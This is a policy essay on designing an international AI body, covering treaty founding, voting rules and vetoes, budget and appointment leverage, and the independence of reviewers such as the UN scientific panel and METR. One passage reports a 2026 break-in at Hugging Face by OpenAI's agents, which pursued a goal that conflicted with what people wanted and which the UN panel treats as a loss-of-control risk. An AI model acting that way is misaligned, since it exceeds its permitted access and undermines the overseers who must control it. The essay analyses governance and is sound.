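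On 8 December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed to the General Assembly that the nuclear powers hand over some of their uranium to a new agency, which would make it available for peaceful uses. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on nuclear weapons first, and talks between the two governments stalled. The United States began drafting a statute without the Soviet Union, working with a small group of friendly states that had nuclear industries or uranium. In December 1954 the Assembly unanimously endorsed the idea of an agency.

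The Soviet Union then changed its mind about taking part, and in early 1956 it joined a group of twelve states, which also included India and Brazil, to revise the draft in Washington. A conference of 81 states at UN headquarters approved the statute that October, and it entered into force on 29 July 1957. The agency already existed when the agreement linking it to the UN was made in November 1957, and the Security Council did not vote on any of these steps.

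The agency's statute needed 18 ratifications, including at least three from Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. This kept the agency from starting without the countries that had the technology, but no single one of the five could block it, since that would take three of them. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests has a stricter clause. India blocked the text in the Geneva disarmament conference, which decides by consensus, so Australia took it to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. But the treaty requires ratification by all 44 states on a list, including the United States, China and India, so any one of them can keep it from entering into force, and thirty years later it still has not done so.

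If an AI treaty could take effect only after both the United States and China had joined, each of them would have this kind of veto. A treaty that required neither might start without any of the countries where companies build frontier models. A middle course would be to require a minimum number of members from a list of states with large data centres, chip factories or AI companies.

Governments agreed to create the IAEA in under four years, partly because it would do little inspecting at first. Under the statute, its inspectors could check projects the agency had helped or facilities that a government chose to place under its control. Its first inspection system, in 1961, covered only small reactors. Most members accepted checks on all their nuclear material only after the Non-Proliferation Treaty entered into force in 1970. An AI agency with a modest first mandate might be founded soon,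 but if its powers grew as slowly as the IAEA's, its inspectors would not have real power until around 2040.

### A framework first and limits later

A framework convention lets governments divide a difficult treaty into stages. It creates a regular conference of its members, which then negotiates protocols that set the actual limits. Each protocol is a separate treaty and binds only the states that ratify it.

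Starting with a general convention and adding binding limits later worked well for the ozone layer. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 asked governments to cooperate and do research. The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 limited the production of chemicals that destroy ozone, and it entered into force in January 1989. Between the two agreements, scientists reported the hole over Antarctica, and chemical companies were developing substitutes they could sell. The climate convention of 1992 was less successful. Its Kyoto Protocol did not enter into force until 2005, and the United States never ratified it. The AI industry looks more like the oil industry than the chemical industry, because AI companies have no substitute for frontier models to sell instead. Even on the ozone timetable, almost four years would pass between the convention and limits in force, which is long enough for several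 generations of models.

In May 2025 an expert panel led by the futurist Jerome Glenn proposed this route for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across nearly all mental tasks. The panel wrote its report for the Council of Presidents of the General Assembly, an association of the Assembly's former presidents, so the report has no official standing. The panel wanted a special session of the Assembly to consider two steps that the Club of Rome also proposes: a framework convention and a feasibility study of a UN agency. The panel also proposed an AGI observatory and an international system for certifying that AGI is secure and trustworthy.

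The Assembly could create the observatory and order the feasibility study by itself, but the convention would need ratification. The panel saw the convention as a way to set levels of risk, with stricter international measures at each higher level and some red lines at the top. The panel left the voting rule to later negotiators, and because it asked only for a study of the agency, it did not have to decide who would sit on the agency's board or who could block it.

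In 2023, Robert Trager of Oxford University and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization, a treaty body that would certify countries and have no power over companies. Its inspectors would check whether a government had adequate rules for civilian AI and enforced them. Member states would then ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell them the chips they needed. A country that didn't fix its rules would lose export markets, so the pressure would come from member states' customs laws. The proposal drew on aviation, shipping and the fight against money laundering, where international bodies already assess how well governments supervise.

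Who could block a certificate would depend on which of these bodies the founders copied. The council of the International Civil Aviation Organization decides by majority. The Financial Action Task Force, which lists countries with weak rules against money laundering, decides by consensus. The idea of using market access is still being proposed. According to allAfrica, President Macron argued at the Barbados summit that accepting the principles of his Paris Call for AI Security should be a condition of market access.

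### Organisations outside the UN

States that cannot wait for the UN can sign a treaty among themselves. In October 1996, Canada invited willing governments to return in fourteen months to sign a ban on landmines, and 122 did. The United States, Russia and China stayed out and could not stop the others. A coalition can also form a link with the UN later, as the IAEA did when it signed its agreement with the UN after its statute was in force. The drawback is that a ban does not limit production by the biggest producers if they don't join.

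China has its own project, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Premier Li Qiang proposed in Shanghai in July 2025 and which would probably be based there. China said WAICO would promote cooperation on innovation, help developing countries that lack AI capacity, and improve coordination of rules and standards. Speaking in Shanghai a year later, Guterres (2026) called WAICO the "natural development" of the AI governance initiative that President Xi launched in 2023. WAICO would still need a formal agreement to become a UN body.

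China's 2025 outline for WAICO did not specify a voting rule. Any member could block a decision if the organization works by consensus, but no single member could if it works by majority vote. Even with majority voting, the host country would still have a good deal of influence through staff and money. The tasks in the outline do not include inspecting or stopping a frontier model.

The clearest design for a body that could stop an AI system includes a veto as a central feature. It is a full draft treaty that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025 in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The institute is a Californian non-profit that wants to stop companies from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks. The treaty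 would limit the computation used to train models and would track AI chips.

The draft's Executive Council would start with only two members, the United States and China. It would set policy and the budget, approve challenge inspections (visits to a site under suspicion) and appoint the head of a Coalition Technical Body, whose experts would do the daily work. The Council would need consensus for any new decision, and any member could also veto the technical body's decisions. The other states in the treaty would have duties but no vote. The Council could invite some of them to join its debates and could add members later.

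The technical body can nevertheless move quickly. If waiting would be dangerous, its director-general can immediately change the limits on training, the size of chip clusters that need monitoring, or the boundaries of forbidden research. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. The draft is not entirely clear about whether the United States or China could veto the change on the first day, but the commentary suggests they could. The technical body can also order a pause in a training run that shows worrying signs. Permission to start a run is harder to get, because medium-sized runs need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, which gives each country another veto.

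Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement mainly by pointing to the power of the United States and China. Most frontier AI development happens in these two countries, so no agreement would work without both. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Powerful states will join only if the treaty serves their security interests. A smaller group of governments can also change the rules faster. Because the two sides do not trust each other, each would keep its own intelligence services and inspectors and give up as little independence as possible.

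These are good reasons to think that the two governments might sign, but the design is weaker once one of them comes under suspicion. Challenge inspections need the Council's approval and new decisions need consensus, so as that article is worded, the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory. Russia did something similar when it used its veto to end the panel that was investigating its dealings with North Korea. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council's members vote against it. American and Chinese intelligence services would still watch each other, which would help, but other countries would have to take their word for what they found.

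The draft describes its Council as an imitation of the nuclear "Board of Governors", but the two are only loosely alike. The IAEA's board has 35 members, and none of them has a veto. Adding members to the AI Council would make it easier to block, since each new member would bring another veto.

Staying outside the UN could make it easier to include Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips but is not a UN member. China would resist any treaty that treated Taiwan as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement used for nuclear inspections, in which Taiwan admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement between the agency, Taiwan and the United States. A UN-linked organisation could make a similar agreement, as the IAEA did, but a small coalition would have fewer governments to persuade.

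### Which proposals really lack a veto

Among the plans for a strong body, only Guerreschi's proposal for an authority in Geneva deliberately excludes a veto. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft includes vetoes and gives reasons for them. Guterres, the expert panel, the Carnegie Council, Trager's group and China's outline of WAICO all left the question open.

Leaving the voting rule undecided does little harm in an observatory that only publishes, but it is risky in a body that is supposed to bind states, because governments that fail to agree on a voting rule usually end up needing consensus. The standard example is the climate convention, whose members could not agree on how to vote at their first conference in 1995, mainly because oil exporters opposed majority decisions. They never adopted a voting rule and have decided almost everything by consensus since. That gives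 each of nearly 200 members a chance to obstruct, though the chair sometimes ignores a lone objector. In Cancún in 2010, the Mexican chair declared a package of decisions adopted over Bolivia's protest and said that consensus did not mean unanimity.

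## Voting rules that no single state can block

Suppose an AI treaty's council of 25 states must decide whether to halt the deployment of a new model. Fourteen members favor the halt and eleven oppose it, including three of the five members that lead the world in AI. Whether the council can halt the deployment depends on its voting rule, which diplomats may have written years earlier.

| Rule | What a halt requires | Result at 14 to 11 | Fewest members that can prevent a halt |
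|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | No member objects | No halt | 1 |
| Great-power veto | 13 votes in favour and none of the five leading states against | No halt | 1 |
| Double majority | 3 of the 5 leading states and 11 of the other 20 | No halt | 3 |
| Two thirds | 17 votes in favour | No halt | 9 |
| Simple majority | 13 votes in favour | Halt | 13 |
| Three quarters needed to stop it | Fewer than 19 votes against | Halt | 19 |
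| Reverse consensus | At least one member does not vote against | Halt | 25 |

The table assumes that all 25 members vote. A 1 in the last column means the rule contains a veto. But a rule can also make blocking too hard. If it takes 19 votes to block a halt, seven members can impose one on the other 18.

### Simple majority and two thirds

The board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly outvotes great powers. Under the agency's statute, each of the 35 board members has one vote, and most decisions need only a majority of those present and voting. On 12 June 2025 the board declared that Iran was not complying with its nuclear obligations, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions (UN Geneva, 2025). China and Russia, either of which could have vetoed the text in the Security Council, cast two of the three votes against it, according to AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's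 'non-compliance'* (2025).

The board passed another resolution on Iran in November 2025, again by 19 to 3, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, and one the following June by 21 to 3, according to Dawn's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran report uranium stocks* (2026). On 9 September 2026 it voted by 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026).

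These margins look overwhelming because the IAEA does not count abstentions. In June 2025 the 19 supporters made up 86 per cent of those who voted for or against, but only 54 per cent of the board. If the statute had required two thirds of all 35 members, or 24 votes, all four resolutions would have failed, including the one that got 23. Drafters should decide whether the threshold is a fraction of all members or only of those voting for or against, as well as whether it is a half or two thirds. Under a rule based on all members, an abstention has the same effect as a vote against, which helps a powerful state whose trading partners would rather not take sides.

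A simple majority lets a body act, but it may drive away the states that expect to be outvoted. In an AI body, the first of these would be the United States, which was on the losing side of the General Assembly committee's vote on AI in November 2026. It would have reason to worry, because most members of a large council would have no frontier AI company and would lose little by halting someone else's model.

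The IAEA reduced this problem by reserving seats. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) counts 13 board seats for states with advanced nuclear technology and 22 that the members fill by election. The advanced states are therefore always on the board, but none can block a decision alone. It also helps that the board has little power to punish anyone. It can find that a state has broken the rules and report it to the Security Council, where the veto applies. A finding does not guarantee inspectors access either. Iran responded to the November resolution by cancelling an agreement on resuming inspections, and as of September 2026 it had not let inspectors into the bombed sites since June 2025. It said that the American and Israeli strikes had made safe access impossible.

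A two-thirds rule gives more protection to a large minority. It would make an AI treaty more acceptable to the leading states, but it could deter countries that want protection from models built elsewhere. In the council of 25, nine members could prevent a halt. A great power would in effect have a veto if eight other members reliably voted with it, and both the United States and China could probably find eight.

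The nuclear test-ban treaty uses a compromise between the two rules to approve inspections. Its executive council has 51 members. The text published by the CTBTO, the treaty's organisation, requires two thirds of all members, or 34 votes, for most decisions of substance, but only 30 votes for an inspection. China had wanted two thirds for inspections too, while an earlier draft would have required only a simple majority. The same proportion as for inspections would be 15 votes in a council of 25, so the 14 supporters of the halt would be one short.

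The *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996) also makes an inspection harder to stop once it has begun. The council must decide within 96 hours of the request, and the inspection does not go ahead if 22 members withhold their support. The team sends a progress report within 25 days of approval, then continues unless a majority of all members, at least 26, votes within 72 hours to end the inspection. The state that requested the inspection and the state to be inspected can both speak, but neither can vote. These rules are untested because the treaty is not in force.

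An AI treaty could also take away the vote of the state whose company faces a halt. This is fair, but it may not change much. If one of the three leading opponents lost its vote, the count would be 14 to 10 in favor, still short of two thirds. The remaining leading states would split two to two, so the double majority would fail too.

### A majority in each of two groups

The Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals comes closer than most treaties to what an AI body would need. Its members can tighten the limits on a listed chemical through an "adjustment", which no parliament has to ratify. The International Environmental Agreements Database's *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol* quotes the rule that these decisions "shall be binding on all Parties". They normally take effect six months after members receive notice. A government that voted against an adjustment must still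 comply or leave the treaty.

The members must first try to reach consensus. They may vote only "as a last resort", in the text reproduced by METI, Japan's industry ministry, and they then need two thirds of those present and voting. At first, the supporters also had to account for at least half of the members' total consumption of the chemicals. This favoured the industrial countries, which used most of the chemicals. A 1990 amendment, published by UNEP (the UN Environment Programme), replaced the consumption test with separate majorities among developing countries that used little of the chemicals and among all the other members.

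In practice, the members have agreed on every adjustment by consensus. The voting rule probably still helped, because a government that holds out alone knows the others can outvote it and so has a reason to bargain.

Under a double majority, countries without AI companies could not impose a halt on the leading states, and the leading states could not write rules for everyone else. In the example, 12 of the 20 ordinary members support the halt, but only two of the five leaders do, so it fails. This arrangement might well be necessary to get the United States and China to join, but it may drive away countries just outside the leading group, which would have AI industries to protect but no special voting power.

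If the leading group contained only the United States and China, a majority would require both, so each would have a veto. With three members, it would take two to block a decision. Weighting votes by compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models, would be the AI counterpart of the old consumption test. But the United States probably has more than half of the world's AI compute, so requiring supporters to hold half of it would give the country an unwritten veto.

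Adjustments are also easier to accept because their scope is limited. They can change the timetable for a chemical already on the list, but adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. An AI treaty could set a similar limit. The council could vote to lower the amount of compute at which a training run needs a licence, but a new kind of restriction would require a new protocol. Governments would then know, when they joined, roughly how far the others could bind them.

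### Measures that stand unless enough states object

Some rules instead let a measure go ahead unless its opponents gather enough votes to stop it. The original Montreal Protocol had a clause requiring members to cut production and consumption of the main ozone-destroying chemicals to half of the 1986 level by the late 1990s. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the European Union's legal database, the cut would apply unless two thirds of the members voting, together accounting for two thirds of total consumption, decided otherwise. In 1990 the members agreed to go further and end production altogether, so the clause was never used.

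Reverse consensus is the extreme version. Its best-known user is the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose expert panels rule on trade disputes between governments. Before 1995, under the trade agreement that preceded the WTO, a ruling took effect only if every government accepted it, so the loser could block it. Under the WTO, a ruling stands unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it, which has never happened. This protects rulings from the loser almost completely, but it also makes a bad ruling nearly impossible to undo. The WTO's founders made this tolerable by adding an appeal court.

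The Chemical Weapons Convention has a milder version for its challenge inspections, which any member can request at any site in another member's territory. Under *Article IX*, the executive council has 12 hours to stop an inspection, and can do so only if it finds the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. The decision requires a three-quarters majority of all council members, which is 31 of 41, and neither the accuser nor the accused takes part. Preparations for the inspection continue in the meantime.

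The right to request a challenge inspection is probably the strongest inspection right in any arms treaty, and no government has ever used it. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the American-led coalition should have requested one after the April 2018 chemical attack in Douma, instead of bombing Syria. Governments have reason to hold back, because a request is a public accusation and backing it up may expose intelligence sources. The accused government could also clean the site before the inspectors arrive and then claim that the inspection had cleared it, or retaliate with a request of its own.

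Governments may not request inspections even when no single state can block them, so an AI treaty should not rely on governments alone to start them. The treaty could give the inspectorate's staff the right to start an inspection, or require one automatically after certain events, such as a serious incident that a company has failed to report.

Rules of this kind are most likely to drive away the states with the most to inspect. The chemical treaty limits the intrusion by normally capping a challenge inspection at 84 hours and letting the inspected state shield sensitive equipment unrelated to the treaty. Halting a model that millions of people use would be far more disruptive, so it seems sensible to reserve these rules for inspections and short pauses, and to require a vote in favor of anything longer. For example, the council of 25 could let a halt begin unless 19 members objected, and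 let it lapse after 30 days unless 13 voted to extend it. The 14 supporters could then start a halt and extend it, while a group of seven could halt a model for at most 30 days.

### How the veto brought back sanctions on Iran

In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in a deal with six powers, in return for an end to UN sanctions. Western governments feared that if Iran broke the deal, Russia or China would veto any attempt to restore the sanctions. Security Council Resolution 2231, which Russia and China both agreed to, addressed this fear. If Iran was accused of breaking the deal, the Council would vote on whether to keep the sanctions lifted, so a veto would restore them.

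The Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2231 on the Iran nuclear deal, as the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015) records. Under the key paragraph, quoted in *Five members belonging to the Non-Aligned Movement*, any party to the deal could notify the Council of "significant non-performance". The Council then had 30 days to vote on a draft that would keep the sanctions lifted. If it did not adopt one, the old sanctions returned without another vote. Because a veto could only defeat that draft, the United States, Britain and France could each use theirs to bring the sanctions back, but Russia and China could not use theirs to protect Iran.

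Britain, France and Germany started the procedure in August 2025. On 19 September the draft to keep the sanctions lifted got four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. A week later Russia and China proposed a six-month extension, which failed by the same vote, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. Each draft needed nine votes in favour and got four, so no member had to use a veto to block them. The sanctions returned at the end of the month.

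Russia and China had reasons to accept the rule in 2015 that would not apply to a general treaty on AI. It covered a single country, which wanted the deal, and it would expire after ten years. A narrow version might still work for AI. Suppose that a treaty gave a country access to advanced chips on condition that it admitted inspectors. If another member complained that it had stopped doing so, the access could end after 30 days unless the council voted to continue it. (The International Criminal Court has a similar arrangement: the Security Council can suspend a case only by passing a resolution, so a permanent member can veto the suspension.)

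In Iran's case, disputes arose because nobody had the job of deciding whether a complaint was valid. In August 2020 the United States tried to use the procedure two years after it had left the deal. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members objected, and the attempt failed. In 2025 Russia and China objected. Russia's representative said there were "no legal or political or procedural reasons" to start the procedure and accused the three European governments of breaking the deal themselves. According to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026), both states still reject the return of the sanctions as invalid.

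Russia and China have been able to act on this view because the committee that supervises the sanctions decides by consensus. By June 2026 it had not held a meeting. The United States had proposed an update to the list of people and companies under sanctions, and the UN's political affairs chief had proposed eight experts to monitor compliance. The committee approved neither, apparently because Russia and China opposed them. The two states also objected to the committee's report on its own work. In September Russia's ambassador said that Moscow would not allow the sanctions to return "under any circumstances", according to The National (2026). The 2015 voting rule restored the sanctions in law, but the committee's ordinary consensus rule let two states seriously obstruct their supervision.

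### Hidden vetoes

Consensus rules like the committee's are the most common kind of hidden veto. Consensus has also shaped the talks on autonomous weapons since the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons took up the subject in 2013. In October 2026 the Peruvian diplomat who was to lead this part of the convention's November conference proposed that its members start negotiating a treaty and complete a draft by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports that 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on such weapons that same month, which suggests that most governments were ready to go further.

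The conference ended on 21 November with less than that. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers kept the 128 members from authorising treaty negotiations. The members told a group of experts to draft "an international instrument" during 2027 and 2028 and put off deciding whether it would be binding. They reached this agreement after 13 years of talks under the consensus rule, and the Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called it a "significant step forward". Campaigners had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. If all 98 belong to the convention, they make up 77 per cent of its members and would have easily won a two-thirds vote.

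Consensus may make sense when states are writing a treaty. The states that objected have some of the world's most powerful armed forces, and a treaty they voted against would not bind them, so there is a serious argument for keeping them in the negotiations. The argument for consensus is much weaker once states have joined a treaty, because they have already agreed to be bound and the remaining question is whether somebody has broken the rules.

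Consensus also works badly for technical lists that need regular updates. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of states that coordinate export controls on arms and technology with military uses. Wasil and colleagues note that other members accuse Russia of blocking updates to its control lists. An AI body would have to revise its lists of chips and dangerous capabilities far more often, so consensus would probably do more harm there.

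Control over appointments can be just as effective. The WTO's appeal court should have seven judges, whom the members appoint by consensus, and three must hear each case. From 2017 the United States refused every appointment, complaining that the court had exceeded its powers and missed its deadlines. By December 2019 the court had too few judges to take a new case, and the last one left in November 2020. A government that loses a dispute can now appeal to a court with no judges, which leaves the ruling without legal effect. The WTO never changed its rule of reverse consensus, but one member's control over appointments has made the rule easy to escape. The drafters of an AI treaty could prevent this by letting a majority appoint the judges and keeping each judge in office until a successor takes office.

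A state can sometimes block a body by staying away. New START, the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, had a joint commission that decided by consensus. When Russia suspended its part in the treaty in February 2023, it had not met the Americans there since October 2021, as Wasil and colleagues recount. Absences can block larger bodies too, though less easily. The IAEA's board needs two thirds of its 35 members present to do business, so 12 absentees could prevent any decision.

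A treaty can also give individual states a veto over whether it enters into force. The test-ban treaty's 30-vote rule has never applied because some of the 44 states whose ratification the treaty requires have still not ratified it.

Control over funding is the hardest of these vetoes to remove. The IAEA's budget needs two thirds of the votes on its board, so 12 of the 35 members can block it. The UN General Assembly can also adopt its budget by two thirds, but since 1986 it has usually sought consensus, largely because of pressure from the United States, its biggest contributor. A large contributor can also stop paying. The test-ban treaty takes away a member's vote once it owes two years' contributions, and one IAEA board member missed the September vote on Iran because it was in arrears. But a government that wants the inspections to end may not mind losing its vote if the inspectors run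 out of money.

An AI treaty could limit the damage by capping each state's share of the budget and building a reserve large enough to cover a year without the biggest contributor. It could also keep last year's budget in force until a majority agrees on a new one.

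## Keeping the reviewers independent

In April 2002 the United States forced out José Bustani, the head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), although no member of the OPCW has a veto. Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, had run it since 1997, and its members had unanimously given him a second term. Washington accused him of mismanagement and threatened to stop paying its dues, which made up more than a fifth of the budget. He said the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty, which would have sent inspectors there before the American invasion. The members dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. An international labour tribunal ruled in 2003 that the dismissal was unlawful and awarded him damages, but his successor was already in office.

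Reviewers are independent if the governments and companies they review cannot instruct, remove or defund them. Abolishing the veto does not protect them, because governments and companies can still influence the evidence a council sees even when no government can block its decisions.

| Point of control | How a state or company can use it | Safeguard | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominations | Put loyal candidates on the list | Open call, with limits per country and employer | Governments trade seats, or reviewers come straight from the firms under review |
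| Terms of office | Refuse to reappoint a critic, or dismiss one | One long term without renewal; dismissal only after a tribunal finds misconduct | Reviewers leave soon after an unwelcome report |
| Money | Threaten to withhold it, or pay only for chosen projects | Compulsory dues in a common fund, with a reserve | Work that annoys a large donor stops |
| Access to evidence | Decide what reviewers see and publish | A legal right of access, and a neutral referee for disputes over secrecy | Conclusions appear without the evidence behind them |
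| Final text | Delete or soften findings | Authors decide, and governments comment publicly | Findings in the full report are missing from the summary |

### The UN's scientific panel

The panel of 40 experts that the General Assembly created in August 2025 is the closest the UN has come to an independent reviewer of AI. The panel's founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), requires the Secretary-General to hold an open call and recommend a single list of 40 names. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and nobody who works for the UN system may serve. Governments can nominate people, but the Secretary-General is only required to give their nominees "due consideration".

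The call for applications ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and drew more than 2,600 from over 140 countries, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*. Particle.news' *UN General Assembly Approves 40-Member AI Panel Over U.S. Objection* reports that the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's digital office reviewed the candidates.

On 12 February 2026 the Assembly appointed the whole list by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and the United States called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that American allies in Europe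 and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China. Ukraine abstained. Its representative said that the Russian nominee had close links with Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank, and might have a conflict of interest.

A single vote on the whole list meant that no government could strike out a scientist it disliked, and two Americans joined the panel although the United States had voted against it. But it also meant that Ukraine could not challenge one name without opposing the other 39. A separate committee that checked each candidate's interests before the vote would have handled Ukraine's complaint better.

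Companies may be harder to keep out than governments. Oweke's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* counts four members whose main job is at a big American technology firm. The resolution makes candidates disclose conflicts of interest, but it does not say who judges those conflicts or when a member must withdraw from a discussion. This arrangement may be tolerable on a panel that summarises research, because many people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them. It would be much less tolerable in a body whose members could halt a model built by their employer's competitor.

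All 40 members' terms end on 11 February 2029, and the resolution has no rule on reappointment or dismissal. At the session that opens in September 2027, the Assembly may also decide whether the panel's mandate continues. The panel's next annual report will come out shortly before then, which gives its members a reason to avoid offending governments.

The panel may assess the opportunities, risks and impacts of civilian AI using existing research, but it may not prescribe policy. Its members have promised, as UN experts on mission, to take no instructions from any government or other source, and no UN body reviews or approves their findings.

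The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) wrote its first report in three months, with one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. It described an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence before they act, but may be too late by the time they have it. It found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and it called the institutions for independent risk assessment "embryonic". The United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China 15 per cent, so most other countries depend on systems they cannot inspect. The panel came closest to a recommendation when it called a UN platform for talks between governments, scientists and AI developers "one promising option".

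The panel's preliminary report presents a "broad consensus" and does not require any member to endorse every point. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, object that this hides the disagreements the panel is supposed to document. They also point out that the panel names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) without giving amounts or conditions, and publishes no declarations of interests for individual members. They say that none of this is evidence of capture. Their remedies include published declarations, a standing committee on conflicts of interest and a common fund in place of earmarked donations. The panel could publish its members' declarations immediately, but governments and the UN Secretariat decide the funding.

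The panel's brief on AI agents, published on 21 September 2026, was a harder test. It examined that summer's break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) summarises the main finding, that three conditions for losing control of AI had come together outside the laboratory. The agents had a goal that conflicted with what people wanted, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that let them. The panel found that stopping these agents did not guarantee that people could control more capable ones. It did not predict a severe loss of control or estimate how likely one was.

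A UN panel criticised the security of a leading American company about two months after the incident, and no government had to approve the brief. Some critics thought the panel had been too kind to the company. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the brief treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical problem and neglected legal liability. The brief did discuss liability, but mainly as one option with difficulties.

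The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI could not investigate for itself. According to its paper *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, it relied on the two companies' disclosures, an investigation by the non-profit evaluator METR, and wider research. Its members can assess only what others choose to release, however independent they are.

### What a reviewer may see and publish

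METR has had more access than the UN panel. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its staff worked at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, but would not have been surprised if the rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

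Readers cannot check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which states that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The company had the right to remove any non-public information, and it said it wanted to withhold details that could help other developers move faster. This is a serious reason, because if the evidence shows how to speed up AI research, publishing it could worsen the problem that METR was measuring.

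METR had negotiated the right to state its main conclusions freely, reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and say whether any finding depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly how much is missing.

Access also let METR compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. In its public risk report in August, the company described the speed-up from AI as "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two but added that a figure above two was plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early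 warning threshold. An outsider with only the public report could hardly have reached that view.

But Anthropic let METR in voluntarily and decided what to redact. A treaty could instead make it a legal duty for companies to admit reviewers, and a neutral referee could rule on each request for secrecy. The full report would go to a small group of officials with security clearance, and the public version would state what was missing and how much the conclusions depended on it. The nuclear agency already works somewhat like this. Its inspectors protect commercial secrets, but its director-general can report a breach to the board without the inspected state's permission.

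Secrecy would be harder to manage for AI, because the officials reading the full report on a company might include citizens of its home country's main rival. The inspectorate could limit that risk by giving the council only its findings and keeping the details of training methods among its own staff. Governments would then have to trust the staff, so choosing them well would matter a great deal.

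### Governments, inspectors or citizens

Governments have the final say on the UN climate panel's Summary for Policymakers, the text that most politicians read, because they approve it line by line. Scientists write the full report, and governments and outside experts comment on the drafts. When government delegates meet the authors to agree on the summary, the authors can refuse changes that contradict the full report, but they find it harder to stop deletions. In Berlin in April 2014, governments removed charts from the summary that grouped countries by income to show whose emissions were growing, though the charts remained in the full report.

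Defenders of line-by-line approval reply that a government cannot easily disown a sentence it has approved. This helps in climate negotiations, where delegates can start from an agreed account of the science. But approval does not guarantee that a government will stay in the process. The United States announced in January 2026 that it was leaving the climate panel. The process is also slow. Oweke puts the climate panel's reporting cycle at six to seven years, far too long for frontier AI.

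Governments can be involved without each having a veto over every sentence. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed an advisory council that could amend or approve the AI panel's report by a two-thirds vote if it failed to reach consensus. Governments have less power over the *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN panel, also leads. According to the UK government's *International scientific report on advanced AI safety*, nominees from 30 countries sit on the report's advisory panel and advise him on its development. An advisory role for governments seems enough for an AI inspectorate too. They could publish their objections beside the findings so that readers could judge both.

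International inspectors work under stricter rules than outside experts. Article 100 of the UN Charter forbids UN staff to seek or accept instructions from any government and forbids governments to try to influence them. The nuclear agency's statute also bans outside instructions and obliges staff to keep industrial secrets. Inspectors have a salary, a contract and a tribunal to appeal to, so they don't depend on their home government's goodwill the way a part-time expert might.

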